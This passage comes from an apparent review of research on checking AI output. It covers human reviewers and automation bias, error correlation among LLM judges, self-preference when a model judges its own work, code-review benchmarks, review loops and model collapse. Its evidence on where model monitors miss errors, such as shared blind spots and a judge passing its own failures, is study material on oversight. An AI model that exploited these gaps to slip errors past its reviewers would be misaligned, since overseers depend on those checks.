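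Earnings per minute rose more clearly, by a reported 81%, though the unadjusted averages of $0.98 and $1.47 differ by only 50%. Pay per task was fixed, so very fast submissions can raise average earnings per minute a lot even when the average time hardly changes.

The finding on quality matters more for review. For the tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had graders mark answers that the models produced alone. Their scores rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People without a model averaged 3.5, and people with one averaged about 4.3, with no visible difference between models. People using a weak model therefore scored about a point higher than the model did alone, while people using the strongest models scored one or two points lower than those models did alone.

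The reported standard error puts the slope between about −0.33 and +0.27 grades per tenfold increase in compute. This range excludes the half-grade improvement of the models alone, so the flat line is not simply a result of too little data. The range does include an improvement of about a quarter of a grade.

Merali proposes that people can improve only work slightly above their own level, and that they edit much better work back towards what they would have written. Merali also suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop once they reach it. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5.

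The trial does not directly support either explanation, because participants did not receive a finished answer to review. They chatted with a model and used as much or as little of its output as they liked. Someone who asked a strong model for a few ideas and wrote the rest herself would score below the model's complete answer without having made the model's work worse. Two of the nine tasks involved correcting a flawed report or criticising a flawed analysis, but the flawed work came with the task, not from the assigned model. To test whether editing lowers scores, a researcher would have to give everyone the same model-written draft and let only some of them change it.

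The tasks also concerned invented companies, so the experiment could not test a human reviewer's main information advantage, which is knowing things like an unwritten policy or last year's outage. The flat line is also not universal. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, an earlier paper with the same main title, gave 1,800 tasks to 300 professional translators. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the model's training compute. This may be because a translator can check each sentence against the original.

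### What helps a reviewer

The bird experiment and the radiologists' results indicate that expertise helps, but even very experienced radiologists went wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewers also seem to do better when they have evidence and time, and when they expect errors.

Evidence helps most when the reviewer can judge it independently of the model. In 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician began with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the harder questions may have produced both convincing citations and less confident physicians. But a model that selects its own evidence can select passages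 that make a wrong answer look right. Explanations carry a similar risk. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

There is less evidence on the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI that was not a language model. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

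Whether reviewers expect errors depends partly on feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session without learning when the AI had misled her. In studies with feedback, human–AI combinations tended to show a small gain over the better of human and AI alone (0.12), while in studies without it they tended to show a loss (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when participants got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not.

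This objection to the discouraging averages is reasonable but tentative. The result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Many real reviewers get feedback, for example from production failures and customer complaints, but it often comes late and covers only the errors somebody noticed.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse when they rely on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres had introduced polyp-detection tools at the end of 2021. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres had AI to 22.4% afterwards (95%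 confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It is not a detection rate in this report's sense, because nobody knew how many patients had adenomas.

The tool was not a language model, and the study was observational. It compared records from before and after the change, so other changes in those months, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It was larger at centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average by chance.

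If the effect is real and carries over to other kinds of review, a team that runs a model before its human reviewers can't assume that they will still find 60% of the errors when the model is unavailable. LeadDev similarly argues that developers who stop building software lose the judgment they need to check it, but it offers no measurements. Reading an agent's code may also preserve more skill than watching a screen for highlighted polyps.

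### Dropping review or redesigning it

Poor human review can be a reason to remove the reviewer. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI working together, and that physicians who oversee the AI might make care worse. The dermatology study gives this limited support, since removing the physicians would have reduced the wrong answers from 128 to 92.

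But that result depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. The physicians could replace any of CORA's answers with their own, and their 67 wrong final answers outnumbered the 31 errors they avoided. If a physician's disagreement had instead triggered a second check, and that check had preserved all 31 corrections and prevented at least 37 of the 67 mistakes, human review would have produced fewer errors than no review. A pipeline can do this by treating a reviewer's objection as a reason to check the output again, which is closer to how pull request comments work.

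Direct evidence also suggests that redesign can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Dividing the work may help too. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

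All these experiments score individual decisions, so they leave out the value of the rules that a reviewer writes.

The traffic-light trial also does not show how much the physicians themselves contributed, because it compared two groups of physicians and had no group in which the models decided alone. The lights came from other models' ratings, and if those ratings identified the flawed recommendations, the three models might have done as well without a physician.

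## Experiments in which one model checks another

A second model could replace the physicians in that trial if it reliably detected the wrong recommendations. But models may miss errors they would have made themselves. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from tasks with a known correct answer, such as exam questions, coding problems with hidden tests, and pairs of responses that people have ranked.

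### How often models make the same mistakes

The simplest method is to give many models the same multiple-choice questions and see whether they pick the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* does this with data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

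Choosing a reviewer from another company only slightly reduces the overlap in the two models' errors. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a stricter measure called CAPA, which has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version uses the probability each model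 gives to every option, not just its final choice. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also had higher CAPA with models from other developers.

In the same paper, nine models judged written answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

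Those models are now old, but the pattern holds for much newer ones. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten small judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model must choose the better of two responses to a prompt, the three were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

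Accurate judges make fewer errors, so a higher correlation between judges doesn't necessarily mean they share more errors. The last column below is a rough calculation from the averages Hossain and colleagues report.

| Judges | Test set | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 16% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 5% |
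| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 19% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 21% |

On RewardBench, the stronger models had far fewer errors in common, although these made up a larger fraction of their total errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns the safety of responses, the stronger models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and two of them were wrong together about as often as two small models. Better models therefore reduce shared errors on some tasks but not on others, and a team can't tell which kind of task it has from the correlation between models' errors alone.

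Adding weak judges to a panel of strong ones can lower its accuracy even though it makes the panel more independent, because the weak judges make too many errors. The small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models (the most capable ones available). But a panel of 11 judges from both groups chose correctly by majority vote on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

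Some of the measured overlap may come from errors in the answer keys. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. This affects the best models most. If 3% of the labels were wrong, and several judges scored 92% with otherwise independent errors, the correlation between their measured errors would be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their estimate for the ten small judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that label errors hardly matter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different class of automated judge. It lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

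*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap in the errors models made when checking AI agents' work against rubrics. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

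This is encouraging for a team that wants a different model as reviewer, but the overlap figures need to be compared with the overlap expected from independent checkers. If overlap means the errors two checkers share divided by all the errors either makes, two independent checkers will overlap by about 5% if each is wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each is wrong 30% of the time. A strict checker and a lenient one will also show little overlap, because one raises false alarms and the other misses errors. Only misses let errors through, and two checkers may share more of their misses than the overall overlap suggests.

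Most of these studies compare judges with each other, but a pipeline depends on how much the reviewer's blind spots overlap with the writer's. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this overlap in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. They tested 18 models from six families and measured how much more often two models failed the same task than its difficulty would predict. They gave easy tasks more weight, since two models that both fail an easy task are more likely to share a blind spot. Judges endorsed wrong answers more often where this excess was larger, with moderate correlations of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and about 0.45 on a set of mathematics problems. When several models voted on an answer, giving less weight to those whose failures overlapped with the writer's or with each other's raised accuracy by 3.5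 points over a simple majority vote.

### Models reviewing their own work

The overlap should be greatest when the same model writes and reviews, as on Lopopolo's team, where Codex reviews its own changes. Researchers call a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model scoring itself above other models doesn't prove this bias, because its answers may be better. To isolate the bias, the paper subtracts a trusted judgment of quality from the model's score.

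Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas or a hidden test for a piece of code. They take only the requirements that an output failed, and measure how often the judge passes it anyway:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

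A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b about 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were between 1.7 and 1.8, and a few judges were close to 1 or below it. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratios were mostly a little above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5 had a high ratio but was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench correct. A ratio of 20 could mean that a judge passes 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models', or 10% and 0.5%, which would have very different consequences for a pipeline. The ratio does show that a judge can be right nearly all the time and still be much weaker on its own errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model reviews itself.

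A high ratio can occur even if the model does not recognise and favour its own text. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, writes code that fits the misreading and then judges it by the same misreading, it will pass faulty code. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but GPT-5 may still misread a problem that is easy for most models. The error escapes review either way, but hiding who wrote the code can help only if the cause is favouritism.

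A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The bias was much stronger when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of requirements. It persisted even for requirements that leave nothing to interpretation, such as a ban on commas.

### Reviewing code

Reviewing a pull request is harder than answering a question or checking a listed requirement, because nobody tells the reviewer what to look for. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark built from comments that people left on real pull requests. Each comment is turned into a test that the original code fails and the corrected code passes. An automated reviewer reads the original code, and a coding agent revises the code to address the automated reviewer's comments. If the revised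 code passes the test, the reviewer gets credit for the issue. After filtering, 234 of the 1,313 human comments remained, from 184 pull requests.

Claude Code passed the most tests (32.1%), followed by Devin (24.8%), PR-Agent (23.1%) and Codex (20.1%). At least one of the four passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. If their successes had been independent and the tests equally hard, at least one tool would have passed about 69% of the tests, so adding more tools helped much less than their separate scores suggest.

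The 32.1% isn't comparable with the 60% detection rate of the human reviewer in the running example. The c-CRAB benchmark contains only issues that a person raised and that the coding agent could fix from that person's comment, so people score 100% on it by construction. A second human reviewer would probably miss many of these issues too. Valid issues that the original reviewer overlooked also don't count toward a tool's score. Two annotators examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful.

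Some tests also pass only with a particular fix. One human reviewer noticed that a database field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a type without that limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising it or documenting it, so it failed the test. About 82% of the tests, including this one, inspect the text of the code. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1% of the 42 tests that run the code.

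The tools did best on robustness and functional correctness, where the evidence is often in the changed lines. They did worse on design and documentation, and passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests on maintainability. In one example, a reviewer on the Lightning-AI project asked for a different way of detecting whether the code was running in Google Colab, purely to match the existing code. A reviewer who doesn't know the project has little reason to object. This pattern fits the theoretical argument about information better than the idea that the tools are generally bad at finding faults. Zhang and colleagues recommend writing down such conventions in files like AGENTS.md.

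A person's verdict is also an imperfect standard. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them who had written each patch. The agents' patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR made a large adjustment for inconsistency among maintainers. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, and the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did.

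The study compares maintainers with a test suite, so it is evidence against dropping review rather than against using a model reviewer. Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's standards. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The 68% figure is just as relevant to testing a model reviewer today, because a model that disagrees with one maintainer about a third of the time may be no less reliable than another maintainer.

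### Checking claims in research papers

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific papers claim by claim. Language models search the literature, rework derivations, compare the paper with its code and, where possible, run the code. They then judge whether each piece of evidence is sufficient. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to these judgments to label each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

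Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers. Of the claims that human annotators considered flawed or questionable, it labelled 6.8% as supported (false support) and 76.4% as issues (issue recall), and left the rest unverified. The researchers then replaced the program with a language model and gave it the same claims, the same evidence and the complete rules. False support rose to 12.4% and issue recall fell to 71.3%.

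The model labelled 80.9% of the sound claims as supported, compared with 77.6% for the program. When the researchers loosened the program's rules, the program labelled 84.7% of the sound claims as supported, with false support of only 10.4%, which was better than the model on both measures. Greater leniency alone therefore doesn't explain the model's false support. Where people can state a decision rule exactly, this is a good reason to write it as code, even if models gather the evidence.

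The experiment is less informative about replacing a person, because no person had been giving the final verdict. Removing the literature search cut issue recall by 14.6 points, almost three times the loss from having a model give the verdict. Removing the check of the experimental design raised false support to 12.7%, about the same as when a model gave the verdict.

### Where model reviewers do better

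Yue and colleagues also compared FactReview with people. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience examined 36 papers, with three students on each paper. The researchers pooled the students' and the system's claims, and other people judged which were valid without knowing their source. On average, a student found 68.3% of the valid claims and FactReview found 88.1%. The students also left 53.6% of their own claims unverified, presumably because checking them would have taken too long.

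This measures how many claims a reviewer finds to check, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding errors. The evidence on finding errors is mixed. FactReview covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues in the students' reports. When it raised something their reports lacked, the students checked the evidence and accepted its judgment 84.6% of the time.

The largest gain came from combining a student reviewer with a model's report. Students working alone found 5.6 known issues per paper in 96 minutes. With FactReview's report they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, and with a report from Codex they found 7.1 in 34 minutes. These results strongly support giving reviewers a model's report, at least when the reviewers are students. They don't show how many of the 9.4 issues FactReview's report would have identified without a student checking it, and an expert in the paper's field might have gained less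 from the report.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, caught more bugs than the contractors the company paid to review the same kind of code, although it also flagged bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a great deal since then and so has the code they review, which leaves fewer and probably subtler bugs to find.

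Newer judges are impressively accurate on some tasks. Three models averaged 92% on RewardBench and GPT-5 scored 97% on LiveCodeBench, which would be hard for a tired reviewer to match over hundreds of items. But the models were graded against an answer key, not compared with a person who reviewed the same items, and someone had already made the questions precise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three models were right only 71% of the time.

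Like the experiments on human reviewers, nearly all of these experiments score one verdict on one output. If the Lightning-AI comment were added to the context file, a model reviewer could enforce it on every later change, but c-CRAB would record only the model's first miss.

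## Experiments in which a system acts on a model reviewer's reports

In a closed loop, the writing model receives the reviewer's report and revises its output. Lopopolo's team runs a loop of this kind with Codex. False alarms matter more in such a loop, because a model that tries to fix a nonexistent fault may damage correct work.

Suppose the model reviewer in the running example flags 55 of the 100 defective outputs, the writing model repairs all 55, and revising a correct output breaks it half the time. At this 55% detection rate, the number of defective outputs left after revision depends on how many of the 900 correct outputs the reviewer also flags. If it flags 2% of them, revision breaks 9, and the number of defective outputs falls from 100 to 54. If it flags 20%, revision breaks 90, and the number rises to 135.

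Repeating the loop makes this worse. At the same rates, a second round brings the total to 147 and a third to 152. The total levels off where each round breaks as many outputs as it repairs:

final errors = N × k / (k + r)

Here N is the number of outputs, r is the share of defective outputs that a round repairs, and k is the share of correct outputs that it breaks. With r at 55% and k at 10%, the number of errors settles at about 154. With k at 1%, it settles at about 18. The starting number of errors doesn't appear in the formula, so with k at 10%, a better writing model that began with 50 errors would also rise to about 154.

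### What the reviewer can see

The number of false alarms depends heavily on what the reviewer is given. Kumar and colleagues, whose example about the cost of a second floor appeared earlier, ran their experiments on seven public datasets covering translations, news summaries, answers based on retrieved passages, instruction following, claims about documents, arithmetic, and a mixed set of questions, dialogues and summaries. In each comparison, the same judge received the same prompt with and without the material that the output had to conform to.

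The clearest detection result comes from a test of three model judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.587, while the worst judge with the document scored 0.775. Supplying the document therefore helped far more than paying for a better model, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

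On news summaries, the article helped only by reducing false alarms. Without it, Gemini flagged 93% of the erroneous sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With it, Gemini flagged about 84% of the erroneous sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A team that counted only the errors caught would conclude that the article had made the reviewer worse.

Extra context can also make reviews less accurate. When Gemini received a correct, human-written summary alongside the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% without the summary. Kumar and colleagues think it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported, although an article can have many accurate summaries. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Providing the source made little difference on dialogues and long documents, and it lowered detection by 7 to 11 points on translations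 out of English.

Some of the other detection results are less reliable. On answers based on retrieved passages, the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points under one method of matching complaints to errors and lowered it by 3 points under another. The figures for the 1,100 claims don't require this matching, so they deserve more weight.

### Acting on the reports

For the main loop experiment, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as limits on length or format. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. Gemini reviewed the responses, each writing model revised its own, and the program counted the constraints met. The models revised one group of responses with only an instruction to revise and no review, and another with a correct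 list of unmet constraints from the program.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other datasets, with Llama as the writer. On IFEval, the judge without the source material received only the response. On HaluEval's questions, it received the question and answer but not the supporting facts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it received the worked solution but not the problem.

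| Feedback to the writing model | IFEval constraints met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, writers given the uninformed judge's reports fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while writers told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The bad reports therefore barely changed the number of repairs but led to about six times as many broken constraints. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the writers broke while editing something else. Correct complaints can also lead writers to break constraints this way.

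The result also depends on how many constraints the writers had met to begin with. They fixed about a third of the constraints they had failed and broke just under a quarter of those they had met. They ended up meeting fewer overall because they had initially met about five times as many as they had failed.

In a longer run on 300 of the responses, the loss grew each round, with the share of constraints met falling from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points over the three rounds. Writers told three times to revise, without any review, ended at 89.9%, about 3 points below those with the informed judge. But that judge's advantage depended on pooling three sets of complaints. When the researchers sampled the judge only once, the writers ended at 87.4%, below the 89.9% reached without review.

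The uninformed judge on IFEval saw less than a real reviewer usually would, so Kumar and colleagues added an arm in which the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a company had put them in a separate system prompt. The writers fixed 28 unmet constraints but broke 66 others, and the share of constraints met fell by 8 points. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same loss. This is the most worrying result for ordinary pipelines, where the reviewer often sees the request but not the policy.

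The HaluEval loop is also realistic, but its result is weaker. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.0) after the uninformed judge's feedback and by 3.0 points when the writer was only told to revise, so the judge's reports may have done no harm beyond that of revising itself.

On GSM8K, the uninformed judge caused no clear loss, since the interval for the 3.7-point drop reached zero. The writer did much worse when it was only told to revise, breaking 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a format constraint by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after solving an arithmetic problem, so it takes the request to revise as a hint that the answer is wrong. Even when Gemini could see the problem, only about 20% of its complaints were correct, and the writer fixed 23 solutions and broke 29.

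With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, uninformed feedback again lowered the result on all three datasets, though on GSM8K the interval again reached zero. Informed feedback raised the result on all three, by 5.7 to 15.7 points. The harm from uninformed feedback therefore seems more consistent across judges than the benefit of informed feedback.

The size of the harm may not carry over to current pipelines. The writers were small models, and a stronger one might reject a wrong complaint instead of acting on it. Pooling three sets of complaints also gave the uninformed judge more chances to raise false alarms. When the writers acted only on the judge's most severe complaint, the first-round loss fell from 10.1 points to 3.8.

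All three authors work at a company, Hosho, and they are unusually frank about their failed predictions. They wrote down 83 specific claims before the relevant runs and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. One success was the prediction that uninformed feedback would do harm on IFEval. Most attempts to predict exact quantities from cybernetic theory failed, including the original ranking of the kinds of feedback. After that failure, they looked at the data and arrived at the explanation that accurate reports help and inaccurate ones harm. This explanation held on the other two datasets, but each of those tests ranked only three kinds of feedback, one of them perfect by design. They also kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify their dates.

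### Models correcting themselves

In the simplest loop, a model reviews its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because asking it to review its answer led it to choose another plausible option.

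Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7% with that help, but a pipeline that already had the correct answers would have little need for the model.

Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a poor first prompt. In a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt had included requirements that the original prompt left out. When the researchers put those requirements in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. They also tested debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

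Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have mostly avoided the large losses but have not made large gains. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. When the models could revise their answers over five turns without feedback, their pass rates changed by −2.5 to +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%.

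When Lee and colleagues told the models which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, so this gain is less impressive than it looks. In a more informative arm, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. It scored 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, so it could do most of the checking and repair itself with the checklist. This suggests that much of a reviewer's value in a pipeline could lie in a good rubric, which she needs to write only once.

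*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) proposes that the gains are small because reasoning models already correct themselves before giving their first answer. However, *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that over 90% of the reflections in such models' reasoning confirm the first candidate answer. Still, when Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in open models' reasoning for *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), the models often corrected them. But a planted error may be easier for a model to spot than one of its own.

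These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may correct themselves better. However, *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that even a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, grew less accurate as it repeatedly refined its answers, while majority voting over separate attempts steadily improved. The paper attributes the decline to earlier wrong drafts, which stay in the model's context and make later attempts more likely to repeat the same mistakes. Starting a fresh attempt may therefore be better than asking for another revision.

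A review loop can also improve what the reviewer checks while making something else worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), a small model used a judge's critiques to revise its list of a study's limitations. The items it kept were more accurate, but the list's coverage of the known limitations fell by 12.6 points because the model polished existing items instead of looking for new ones.

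### Training on reviewed output

The loops above leave the writing model unchanged. Developers can also train a model on generated text, which carries the generator's errors into the next round and tends to be less varied than human text. Repeated training on such text can make models worse, which is called model collapse.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) took a small model that computes the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard problem in linear algebra, and used its predictions to train a new model. Even with 10 million predictions, 50 times as many examples as the first model had trained on, the new model was less accurate than the first. When a program kept only the predictions that were close to correct, accuracy nearly doubled compared with unfiltered training.

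The first model could generate better answers but couldn't pick them out. With 50 candidates per problem, at least one was within 1% of the true answer 60.4% of the time. The candidate the model rated most likely was that close only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single attempt (20.2%).

A filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the generated examples is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct examples and ψ of the wrong ones. The wrong examples outnumber the correct ones after filtering if p × ψ is greater than (1 − p) × φ. This happens when p exceeds

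p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, with two possible labels, simple models and unlimited data, the trained model is always right if the error rate before filtering is below p* and always wrong if it is above. Without filtering, p* is 50%, and with a perfect verifier it is 100%. The model reviewer in the running example keeps 45% of the wrong outputs, and if it keeps 98% of the correct ones, p* is about 69%. A pipeline with a 10% error rate would seem to be safely below this threshold.

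Shared errors can remove that margin in parts of the data. Suppose the writer gets 70% of the calls to one library wrong, and the reviewer, which has the same blind spot, keeps 80% of those wrong calls. About two thirds of the calls to that library that survive filtering are then wrong, so training would reinforce the mistake even though the data as a whole look clean.

A model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at judging them. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and trained it on a selection of them. Choosing the summaries most similar to human-written ones worked best, and training on the top eighth by this measure beat training on the full set of human summaries. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, but the ones it chose were about as useful as a random selection. Llama-2 did improve when trained on summaries it had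 chosen from its own output.

This seems to be evidence against using a different model as the reviewer, but neither model reviewed the summaries in the ordinary sense. Each selected the text that was most predictable to it, and predictability may be a poor measure of accuracy. Feng and colleagues also point out that Llama-2 had new articles to summarise, so it wasn't learning only from its own output.

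The effect of one round may not last. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) distinguishes near-term improvement from long-term convergence. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a constant amount of filtered data per round first improved and then got worse, while those given more data each round generally maintained their performance better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that political bias can grow over repeated rounds even when developers keep model collapse under control. A verifier can filter out only the faults it detects, so any bias it accepts can pass into the next model.

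### Signals from outside the loop

The loops that improved most had a signal the writing model couldn't supply itself: a constraint checker, an answer key, a source document or a checklist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, draws the same conclusion from dozens of papers. It describes a shift from self-critique towards refinement overseen by people, and calls this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

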